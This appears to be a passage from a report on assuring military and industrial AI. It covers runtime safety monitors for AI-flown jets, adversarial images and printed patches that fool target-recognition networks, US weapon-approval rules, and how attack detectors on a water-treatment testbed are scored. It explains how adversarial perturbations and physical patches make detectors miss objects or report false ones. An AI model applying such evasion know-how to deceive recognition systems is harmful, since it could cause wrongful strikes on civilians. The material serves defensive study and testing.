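An attacker could delay the recovery with false navigation signals or a corrupted terrain map, or alter performance data so that the monitor overestimates how tightly the aircraft can pull up. An attacker might also want to trigger the backup unnecessarily. If false radar signals made another aircraft seem to be on a collision course, a correctly working monitor would turn the fighter away from its target.

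A shared fault could defeat several layers of protection at once. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft. A runtime filter would prevent collisions, the safety trips would be the second layer, and a safety pilot would be the last. If the filter and the trips used the same faulty position data, both could fail to detect the danger. The pilot could still look out of the window, which is one reason the test would take place only in daylight and clear weather.

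The quality of the AI still matters. If it made a potentially fatal mistake once every 1,000 flight hours, and its protection failed independently once in every 100,000 mistakes (the best performance in the SIL 4 band), the aircraft would crash about once in 100 million hours. That is ten times more often than the limit for catastrophic failures allows. The tutorial therefore describes runtime assurance as added protection, not a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

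The backup controller can also be hard to design, because a pull-up that avoids the ground may steer the aircraft into a wingman. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a filter for avoiding both other aircraft and forbidden areas, including in simulations of an X-62 under neural-network control. It concluded that designing backup controllers still needs significant research.

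Some hazards, such as attacking the wrong aircraft, have no simple limit to check. The ACE team trained its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and to fire only with a clear line of fire. A monitor could check rules like these from the positions of the aircraft, but it couldn't confirm that a target is an enemy, because position and speed don't establish identity. The Tornado over Kuwait met every criterion for being classified as a missile. No manoeuvre can take back a missile already fired at the wrong aircraft, so armed forces also have to rely on testing and on rules about who may authorise an attack.

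*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier work on runtime assurance for focusing mostly on the vehicle's immediate safety. It proposes also checking whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to finish its mission and stay out of restricted areas. Someone must still define the mission and those areas in advance.

### Flying without a safety pilot

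The X-62A dogfights were simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In the 2026 HAVE HEAT trials, however, AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target, making 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force Test Pilot School*). A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users (Aerospace Testing International). In another project, Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School flew an agent for evading missiles (The Aviationist, 2026).

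AI agents have also begun to fly ordinary F-16s fitted with an add-on kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA presents the switch as the safeguard and doesn't mention an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips. It plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that many hard questions remained about how trustworthy combat AI would be in real war.

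The Air Force is moving faster with uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. On a later flight of more than four hours, it used software from Collins, the company behind the cruise adviser (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October 2025, and the company stressed its semi-autonomous flying (Losey, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, 2025). In a July 2026 exercise, ground crews loaded the YFQ-44A with inert air-to-air missiles, and it flew alongside crewed aircraft in local airspace (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). Both types are due to join crewed aircraft in a larger exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how they work together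 (Trevithick, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out how to fly them. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, both manufacturers received production contracts in June, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

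A person in another cockpit can't do the X-62A safety pilots' job, because they would have to notice the problem over a radio link that an enemy may jam, while flying their own aircraft. Kendall argued in 2023 that people who try to intervene in an AI's air combat will lose because they react too slowly. If he is right, automatic protection matters even more when there is no pilot aboard. Taylor and ExecutiveGov describe how people give uncrewed aircraft orders, but not what the aircraft do when their autonomy software fails. On the X-62A, a safety trip only has to keep the jet stable until a pilot takes over, but an uncrewed aircraft also needs a backup that can fly it home and land it.

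## Military target recognition: attacks, testing and permission to operate

Target-recognition software searches images from drones, aircraft and satellites for objects such as vehicles and aircraft, and reports what it finds to an operator or a weapon. The people it is used to find have good reason to deceive it. Runtime assurance, which kept the X-62A within its flight limits, helps little here because no simple limit separates a tank from a bus. Armed forces therefore have to test these systems against deliberate attacks and decide who may approve them. In the United States, the approval rules are changing quickly, partly because the Pentagon's leaders regard slow approval as a danger in itself.

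### How small changes add up

A very simple recogniser could take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiply each of the 10,000 values by a weight, and add up the results. If the total is above zero, it reports a vehicle.

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker slightly darkens every pixel with a positive weight and slightly brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each changes by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. On average, one such change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by

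10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

A vehicle that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the recogniser no longer reports it.

Random noise of the same strength does far less, because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically moves the score by

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02,

a hundred times less than the attack. For an image with a million pixels, the attack would be a thousand times stronger than the noise. A recogniser can therefore pass every test with grainy or dusty images and still fail against an attacker.

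Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Real recognisers are not linear, but many use ReLU units, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and a ReLU network behaves linearly as long as the same units stay active. The simple sum is therefore often a good approximation for small changes. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without a copy, an attacker may be able to train a substitute and calculate the changes on that, because an input that fools one network often fools another.

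An enemy usually can't adjust every pixel in a drone camera's image, but can paint a roof or lay a printed sheet on it, which changes fewer pixels by a larger amount. In the example, changing 400 pixels (4% of the image) by 0.5 each also lowers the score by 2. A person can easily see the pattern, but it looks like decoration or rubbish, and there may be nobody looking.

### From digital images to printed patterns

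In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested adversarial patches as camouflage for aircraft. They digitally added patterns to aerial photographs and varied their size, number and position. A pattern covering a small part of an aircraft could stop the detector from finding the aircraft. They concluded that such patterns were a realistic alternative to camouflage nets, which are impractical for objects as large as aircraft.

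A pattern added to an image by computer has exactly the colours and angle that the attacker chose. A printed pattern looks different because printers reproduce some colours badly, shadows fall across the sheet and the camera moves. Distance also removes fine detail. If each pixel of a satellite image covers 30 cm of ground, a car is about 15 pixels long and 6 wide, and any detail in the pattern finer than 30 cm disappears.

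In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues made physical patterns, placed them on or beside cars, and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made the detector significantly worse at finding the cars. Placing a pattern beside a car is useful to an attacker because the car can still drive away, though it then loses the pattern's protection.

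Attackers can also make a detector report something that isn't there. In *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg and colleagues published more than 1,000 ground-level photographs of printed patterns in public places, taken from various distances and angles and in different light. The patterns were much less reliable in these uncontrolled conditions, but some still produced the false detection their designers intended, mostly when the designers had access to the detector and occasionally when they did not. The researchers also found that other software could often flag the patterns as suspicious.

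A success rate from any of these experiments applies to one detector, one set of patterns and one range of distances, so it is a poor guide to how often a military system would fail. The experiments do show that the attack still works when the pattern is printed and viewed in ordinary daylight. For a weapon, a false detection is probably worse than a missed one. Failing to detect a tank means a missed opportunity or a threat to nearby troops, but a bus that the software reports as a tank may become a target.

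### What defences achieve

The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used this method on small photographs in ten categories. Their best network was right about 94% of the time on ordinary images and 74% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Undefended networks can exceed 99% on ordinary images but get almost none right under attack.

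*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu et al., 2023) reports tests on larger photographs in a thousand categories. The most robust network's accuracy fell from about 79% to 60% when attacks changed pixel values by at most 4 steps out of 255.

These scores come from attacks that the testers tried, so a better attack might lower them. Proofs would rule that out, but in the verification competition, the network tested against changes of 8 steps had guarantees for only 35% of similar photographs. The benchmarks also limit how much each pixel may change, a limit that doesn't apply to an attacker who paints an object.

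Many defences against adversarial examples have seemed stronger in testing than they were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one. The original tests had mostly used attacks that weren't properly adapted to the defence. For instance, a defence can make it hard to calculate which pixel changes would fool the model, even though such changes still exist.

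DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ended in 2024, sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack. It left the rest of the Defense Department mainly with resources for testing defences: a virtual test platform called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, the APRICOT photographs and training material. A developer can now try a defence against many attacks before relying on it, but GARD did not produce a general defence that a programme office could install.

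Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete military systems. DARPA wants to build a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces expect to use within a few years. The team will combine attacks on models, such as poisoned data and physical patterns, with hacking and electronic warfare. Testing the whole system could show that a successful attack on the detector is harmless because a second sensor catches the mistake, or that two weaknesses that look minor separately are dangerous together.

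### Two tests that can both miss the attack

Military organisations already test safety and computer security, but different people usually do the two jobs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who work for the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how a system can pass both tests and still be vulnerable to an attack that neither covers. The penetration testers look for familiar weaknesses in the software but don't try altered images. The safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider what the robot will do if a pattern deceives its camera.

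Kapusta and colleagues propose an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. The top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. For a target recogniser, one supporting claim might be that it doesn't mistake buses for tanks. The developers would have to support that claim with ordinary tests, tests with adversarial patterns and evidence about the training data. Someone who reads the whole argument is more likely to notice if the tests with adversarial patterns are missing.

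They expect this to speed up approval, because developers would know from the start what evidence they needed. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and doesn't measure the time saved. A well-argued case can also leave out an attack that its writers didn't think of.

### What the authorising official sees

Before a US military computer system may operate, a senior person called the authorising official must accept the security risk that remains. The ordinary process for reaching that decision is the Risk Management Framework. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), now in its second version, adapts the process to AI. In outline, the additions are these:

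| Step | Ordinary task | Addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and categorise | Judge the harm if information leaked, changed or became unavailable | Include training data, inputs and outputs, and review the rating if the system produces new kinds of information |
| Select and apply protections | Choose from a standard catalogue | Use separate lists for the model and the computers that run it; trace where data and models came from; monitor training for tampering |
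| Assess | Check that the protections work | Test the model as well, and retest it after security fixes to the computers |
| Authorise | Accept or refuse the remaining risk | Add the model's evidence to the file for the system that runs it |
| Monitor | Keep checking for weaknesses | Look for drift from trained behaviour, floods of junk data and hostile queries; agree in advance when to retrain |
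| Retire | Erase sensitive information | Include the model's weights, training data and test results |

The computers and software around the model need authorisation, but the model doesn't need its own. Adding a model to an already authorised system typically doesn't require a new authorisation decision. The security team must still check that the model brings no unacceptable risk, and the authorising official makes the final decision. If the risk has changed, the system should go through authorisation again.

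The file that reaches the official should contain:

- where the model came from and how its developers trained it;
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in the program;
- the results of security scans, security tests and tests of the model itself;
- records of changes to the model and documents from its purchase;
- any weaknesses that remain, with a plan for dealing with them.

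If a scan finds a serious weakness that engineers can't repair before deployment, the official must either refuse authorisation or justify the decision in that plan. The official may also accept a system without monitoring, but must document the reasons.

This process largely leaves open the most important question about a target recogniser, which is how well it must perform under attack. The guide sets no minimum robustness score, and the department admits that there is no single answer to how much security evidence is enough. Authorising officials should take the model's performance into account but are not responsible for it. An official could therefore receive a complete file showing that the recogniser scores 74% under attack, and would have to decide without a standard whether that is acceptable.

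Many of the recommended protections are ordinary computer security, such as managing accounts, encrypting data and logging people out. These make it harder to steal the model, and a stolen copy makes attacks easier to design. They don't stop someone from painting a pattern on a roof to evade recognition. The guide lists evasion among 23 threats to deployed systems and recommends the same general measures for all of them: secure configuration, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Elsewhere, it calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, which matter more than these measures for dealing with a painted roof.

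The department offers the guide as best practice, and its organisations choose which recommendations suit their systems. The framework underlying the guide is also being replaced. In September 2025 the Defense Department, which had adopted the secondary name Department of War that month (Congressional Research Service, 2026), announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025), the department thought the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work.

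The Department of War still listed the guide in its online library in July 2026, after that announcement, next to the old framework's instruction. A new instruction on software development took effect on 8 September, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that it requires certain AI services to meet the guide's security requirements. Those requirements are therefore binding in at least one setting, though it is software development rather than target recognition.

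### Rules for weapons

If the recogniser is part of a weapon, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also applies. It aims to reduce the chance and consequences of failures in weapons with autonomous functions. The directive requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, so testing target recognition without any attempt at deception would not be enough. Developers must also test again after significant software changes, including those that come from machine learning.

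All US weapons go through testing and review. For autonomous weapons, the Defense Department adds a review by senior officials before development and again before the weapon goes into use. Some categories are exempt from this added review, including human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would presumably be exempt, although Patriot's errors in 2003 happened under human supervision.

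The 2023 version mostly made an existing procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to coordinate reviews, but set no major new limits on what developers may build.

It is hard to tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. By August 2023 an official said that reviews had begun, but would not discuss them because the details were classified. Congress has since asked for more information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a provision on notification when the department waives the directive's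 requirements.

The directive also applies to weapons, whereas a recogniser may only give an analyst suggested targets. The analyst's decision can still depend almost entirely on the software, much as the Patriot crew's decision depended on the computer's classification of the Tornado. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system and updating the definitions to match. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated but thinks replacing them would go too far.

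Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in *JSP 936* (2024), its directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI across defence, including software unrelated to weapons, and requires assurance throughout a system's life. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers who are responsible for their use of AI. Its broad scope avoids the argument about whether a recogniser counts as a weapon, but officers responsible for everything from payroll software to missile guidance need some way to tell which projects deserve the most scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems.

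On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the American directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and requires annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, along with plans for a test range.

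Its demanding definition of robustness requires a system to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Aviation regulators ask for evidence only within stated conditions. The military definition makes sense because an enemy will try to create conditions that the designers did not intend, but nobody can test everything outside a stated range. The definition also doesn't specify the level of performance, so someone else must choose it.

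### The dispute over speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, treats military AI as a race and accepts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI systems that are imperfectly aligned with what their users want. In September Hegseth told soldiers that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports.

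Evidence supports the argument for faster approval. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) cite Ukraine, where rapid software changes have influenced the fighting within months. European armed forces have traditionally taken 10 to 20 years to acquire a system, while an AI model may need an update within hours. If approval takes two years, the enemy may have repainted or replaced the vehicles a recogniser was trained to identify, which can make it less safe as well as less useful.

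Hegseth's memorandum on drone defences, signed on 28 September 2026, applies this reasoning to approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials must sign an explanation if they refuse a request, and if tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while others finish the paperwork. The aim is to cut the time for authorising tested systems from months to days or weeks, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The department issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

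Much of this cuts waiting, which reveals nothing about a system's safety, rather than testing. The rule on repeated safety reviews is riskier for machine learning. A service may not repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. What counts as a material change is fairly clear for a gun. But a recogniser can stay the same while snow covers the ground, and this distribution shift may make the earlier test results worthless. A good deal will depend on whether officials treat the snow as a material change.

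Senator Ruben Gallego made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision of Directive 3000.09 could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. He also raised a risk that ordinary safety analysis would miss. US forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly, and a host country might withdraw these after a fatal mistake. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such a mistake by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. If a pattern made the system mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, the political reaction could do more damage than the strike itself.

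DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that Trump's memorandum also reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The memorandum still lists assurance alongside faster adoption among its four main policies, and requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. But it sets deadlines for both adoption and assurance without specifying which takes priority if a system isn't ready in time.

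In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons for the whole department. Hegseth said it duplicated others' work, and the individual services do have their own testers. But those testers work for the organisations that want the weapons, and an independent office exists partly to check them.

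Plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command raise the same difficulty. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Testing by people who understand the technology and talk to its users could be quicker and better, but it could also leave the command assessing its own work. The proposal was still only in the Senate's version of the bill that autumn.

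The two sides disagree less about facts than they appear to, and a single rule about how quickly to deploy military AI will be wrong for some systems. Suppose a base loses one soldier a month to drones, and three months of testing would delay a defence that stops all the attacks. Three soldiers would die during the delay, so testing is justified only if it can be expected to prevent more than three deaths, for example by having a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would kill 40 people. That seems unlikely for a defensive system in a remote area, but more plausible for a weapon that searches for targets near a city, especially if an enemy who discovers the fault can use it repeatedly.

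The calculation also assumes that people will find and repair faults after fielding. In peacetime tests someone knows what was on the ground, but in war the software's own report may be the only evidence that a vehicle was a tank, so errors can go uncounted for a long time. Fast fielding is easier to defend when the programme has a way to discover its mistakes.

The department usually answers such worries by pointing to human control. An official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a person is always involved in critical decisions and remains responsible for them. Yet the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* says the doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of future wars may require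 fully autonomous systems, while warning of serious moral and legal problems if forces rely on AI alone. Faster operations would leave the people monitoring these systems less time to notice a wrong label, a problem the Patriot crews already had.

### Working while degraded

A unit under attack can't safely switch off its target recognition, because it might then miss the next drone. Automatic shutdown is also easy to exploit, because if the software switches itself off whenever it detects a suspicious pattern, the enemy can disable it by scattering such patterns around, without having to design one that fools it.

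Military systems therefore need to be able to keep working with fewer functions. Sofia and colleagues call for graceful degradation, in which software monitors itself and drops some functions instead of failing completely. A recogniser that detects that its labels may be unreliable could still mark where objects are and leave a person to identify them. It could also rely more on radar or infrared, since a pattern printed to fool a camera may not affect other sensors. That helps only if the software that combines the sensor data doesn't let a high-confidence camera result override the other sensors. Operators could also return to an earlier version of the model, an option the Tailoring Guide recommends providing, though that version probably shares many of the same weaknesses.

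When a recogniser is impaired, there must be enough analysts to check the extra objects it refers to them. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects a day and normally refers 1% of them. At one minute each, checking them takes less than two hours. If the recogniser is impaired and refers 10%, the work rises to nearly 17 hours. A unit with one analyst on duty would either fall far behind or start approving labels without looking, which would remove the human check when it was needed. Testers can find out beforehand whether analysts can keep up by running exercises with the recogniser impaired.

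Permission to fire should also narrow as confidence in the system falls. A force might let a system that is working normally recommend strikes but allow a degraded one only to warn, except where troops are under direct attack. Somebody has to set these limits in advance, because a crew in the middle of an attack is badly placed to judge how far to trust a damaged system.

A supplier can also make a system unavailable. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memorandum followed a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A unit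 that depends on a remote service can lose it through a contract dispute as well as a cut cable, so it needs a local model or a practised way of working without a model.

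## A water-treatment testbed: attack detectors that learn

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design where researchers stage attacks. Its recordings have become a standard test for software that learns how a plant normally behaves and raises an alarm when the readings look wrong. Published scores are often high, but a common scoring rule inflates them so much that random alarms can outscore trained detectors.

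### The plant and the attacks on it

SWaT produces five gallons (19 litres) of clean water a minute in six stages. It stores raw water, adds chemicals, filters the water through fine membranes, destroys the remaining chlorine with ultraviolet light, forces the water through reverse-osmosis membranes and stores the treated water. Each stage has a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the pumps and valves. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports 24 sensors and 27 actuators, which include the pumps and valves.

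In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (2017), Goh, Adepu and colleagues describe recording all 51 signals once a second for 11 days in December 2015. The plant ran normally for seven days, and in the other four the team attacked it by intercepting messages on its network and replacing the sensor readings in them. They count 36 attacks, which lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Of these, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator, four targeted several in the same stage, and six targeted more than one stage. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the web page of iTrust, the centre that runs the testbed, lists 41 attacks.

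One attack was meant to make the raw-water tank overflow. The team shut off the pump that empties the tank and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes. In another attack, they raised the reported level of a later tank to 1,100 mm, so the controller kept pumping water out even though the tank was running low. This could eventually have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

### How a detector learns what is normal

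Most of these detectors learn to predict. In the version that Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested, a neural network receives the last 50 seconds of readings and predicts the next value of each signal. The software then compares the predictions x̂ with the real readings x and averages the squared differences over all n signals:

E = (1/n) × Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

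If E exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Other detectors compress the current readings and try to reconstruct them. The reconstruction is inaccurate for combinations of readings that did not occur in training.

Developers usually train detectors on normal data alone, because recordings of attacks are rare and the next attack may be different. That caution seems justified. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested learned industrial detectors on attacks left out of their training and found that the detectors did not generalise well enough to catch these attacks, although earlier work had reported detection rates above 99%.

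Fung and colleagues set the threshold for their neural networks so that 99.95% of the errors on normal data fell below it. Because E is an average, one badly wrong signal may not push it over the threshold. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The error on that sensor did not trigger an alarm. The detector reacted more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had begun to behave abnormally.

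### What the scores say

Researchers usually report three numbers. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the attack time that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT with a recall of 0.766, which implies a precision of about 0.91. In the same comparison, principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, had a precision of 0.852 but a recall of only 0.528, because it missed attacks that developed gradually. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) claims an F1 of about 0.98 for a model that uses only ten of the 51 signals and is small enough for limited hardware. It compares this with 0.88 and 0.94 from earlier studies, but scores are hard to compare across papers when the signals,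 time windows and thresholds differ.

F1 also doesn't measure detection delay. Fung and colleagues ran their detectors on 156 manipulations from two testbeds, SWaT and one for water distribution, and from a simulated chemical plant. Their convolutional network detected 103 of them: 52 within the first 50 time steps, ten within the next 50 and 41 later. A time step in SWaT is one second, so many of these alarms came within a minute. Whether a later alarm is still useful depends on the process, since a tank may take many minutes to overflow but a pump running dry might fail sooner.

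### How random alarms can win

The trouble comes from a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the scorer treats every second of that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) gives a sensible reason for this, arguing that plant operators care whether the detector caught the event at all, not how many times its score crossed the threshold.

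The difficulty is that attacks in the SWaT recording are long. The part used for testing contains 449,919 records, taken one second apart, of which 54,621 (12.14%) belong to attacks. Divided among 36 attacks, that is about 25 minutes each. Suppose a program ignores the plant and raises an alarm at random in 0.1% of all seconds. Its chance of hitting a 1,500-second attack at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

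After point adjustment it gets credit for about 42,000 attack seconds, against some 400 false alarms. Its precision is 99%, its recall 78% and its F1 0.87. Without the adjustment it has found about 55 attack seconds, and its F1 is 0.002. If it raises random alarms three times as often, the adjusted F1 rises to about 0.98. (The real attacks differ in length, which makes the short ones harder to hit.)

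Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, demonstrated this on the real recording. They compared published detectors with random scores and two other trivial methods, each at the threshold that gave it the best result. Some of the F1 scores were:

| Method | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.935 |
| USAD | 0.791 | 0.846 |
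| OmniAnomaly | 0.782 | 0.866 |
| THOC | 0.612 | 0.880 |
| DAGMM | 0.550 | 0.853 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.789 | 0.869 |
| Size of the readings alone | 0.781 | 0.873 |
| Random scores | 0.216 | 0.969 |

With the adjustment, random scores beat every trained detector. The adjustment also changes the ranking of the trained detectors, moving THOC above USAD. Without the adjustment, random scores get 0.216, about the same as a program that sounds the alarm every second.

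The untrained network's score is at least as worrying, because it doesn't depend on point adjustment. The network outputs values close to zero whatever it receives, so its "prediction error" is just the size of the readings, yet it scores within about 0.02 of the best trained detector. This is probably because many SWaT attacks push a reading far outside its usual range, in one case 36 standard deviations from the average. A simple limit on each sensor might catch many of them.

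Dropping the adjustment can also be unfair to a detector, since some seconds labelled as attack look like normal operation. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest crediting a whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it. Over the full range of K, a trained network averaged 0.88 and random scores averaged 0.41. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested a dozen scoring rules on benchmarks other than SWaT. A single random run rarely looked good under any of the replacements for the adjustment, but under one of them, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector in a quarter of the cases. A researcher who tries several random seeds and reports only the best can therefore still make a poor detector look good.

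Evaluation practice in 2026 was mixed. *PhaseNet++* (2026) used no point adjustment and set its threshold from normal data. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) searched for the threshold that gave the highest F1. That search requires knowing when the attacks happened, so it cannot be used at a plant that has never been attacked.

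### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it is wrong in only 0.1% of normal seconds, that makes

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day.

Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 14 hours. The stricter threshold that Fung and colleagues used would still give about 43 a day, assuming the plant keeps behaving as it did in the recording. False alarms often come in bursts, so the operators might see fewer separate incidents, but F1 doesn't measure this.

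False alarms barely affect the scores on SWaT because attacks take up an eighth of the test period. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attack seconds and 0.1% of normal ones. On the SWaT recording, it correctly flags about 43,700 seconds and falsely flags about 400, a precision of 99%. In a plant that suffers one 25-minute attack a year, the same detector correctly flags 1,200 seconds a year and falsely flags about 31,500, a precision below 4%.

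To raise only one false alarm a week, the detector could be wrong only once in 604,800 decisions. SWaT's seven normal days contain about 495,000 records, which is too few even to find the right threshold. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) does measure the average time between false alarms, which is the relevant quantity. One of its methods raised none in 400,000 steps of normal SWaT data. This shows, with 95% confidence, that its false alarms are on average at least 133,523 steps apart, or about 37 hours if a step is one second.

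Requiring the error to stay high for, say, 30 seconds would remove brief false alarms but delay warnings of real attacks. It would do little to prevent longer false alarms, such as those during unusual maintenance.

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, mostly in security or engineering roles. Three complained of too many false positives, which sent them on "wild goose chases". Two said that alarms came with too little data and context to trace the cause. Seven people are too few to measure how common these problems are. But operators who get dozens of alarms a day could stop checking them properly, as an overloaded target-recognition analyst might.

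### Attackers who hide

The people who attacked SWaT mostly didn't try to hide. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that when they commanded a pump or valve to change, the change was usually visible in the data. A real attacker who knew about the detector could hide such changes better.

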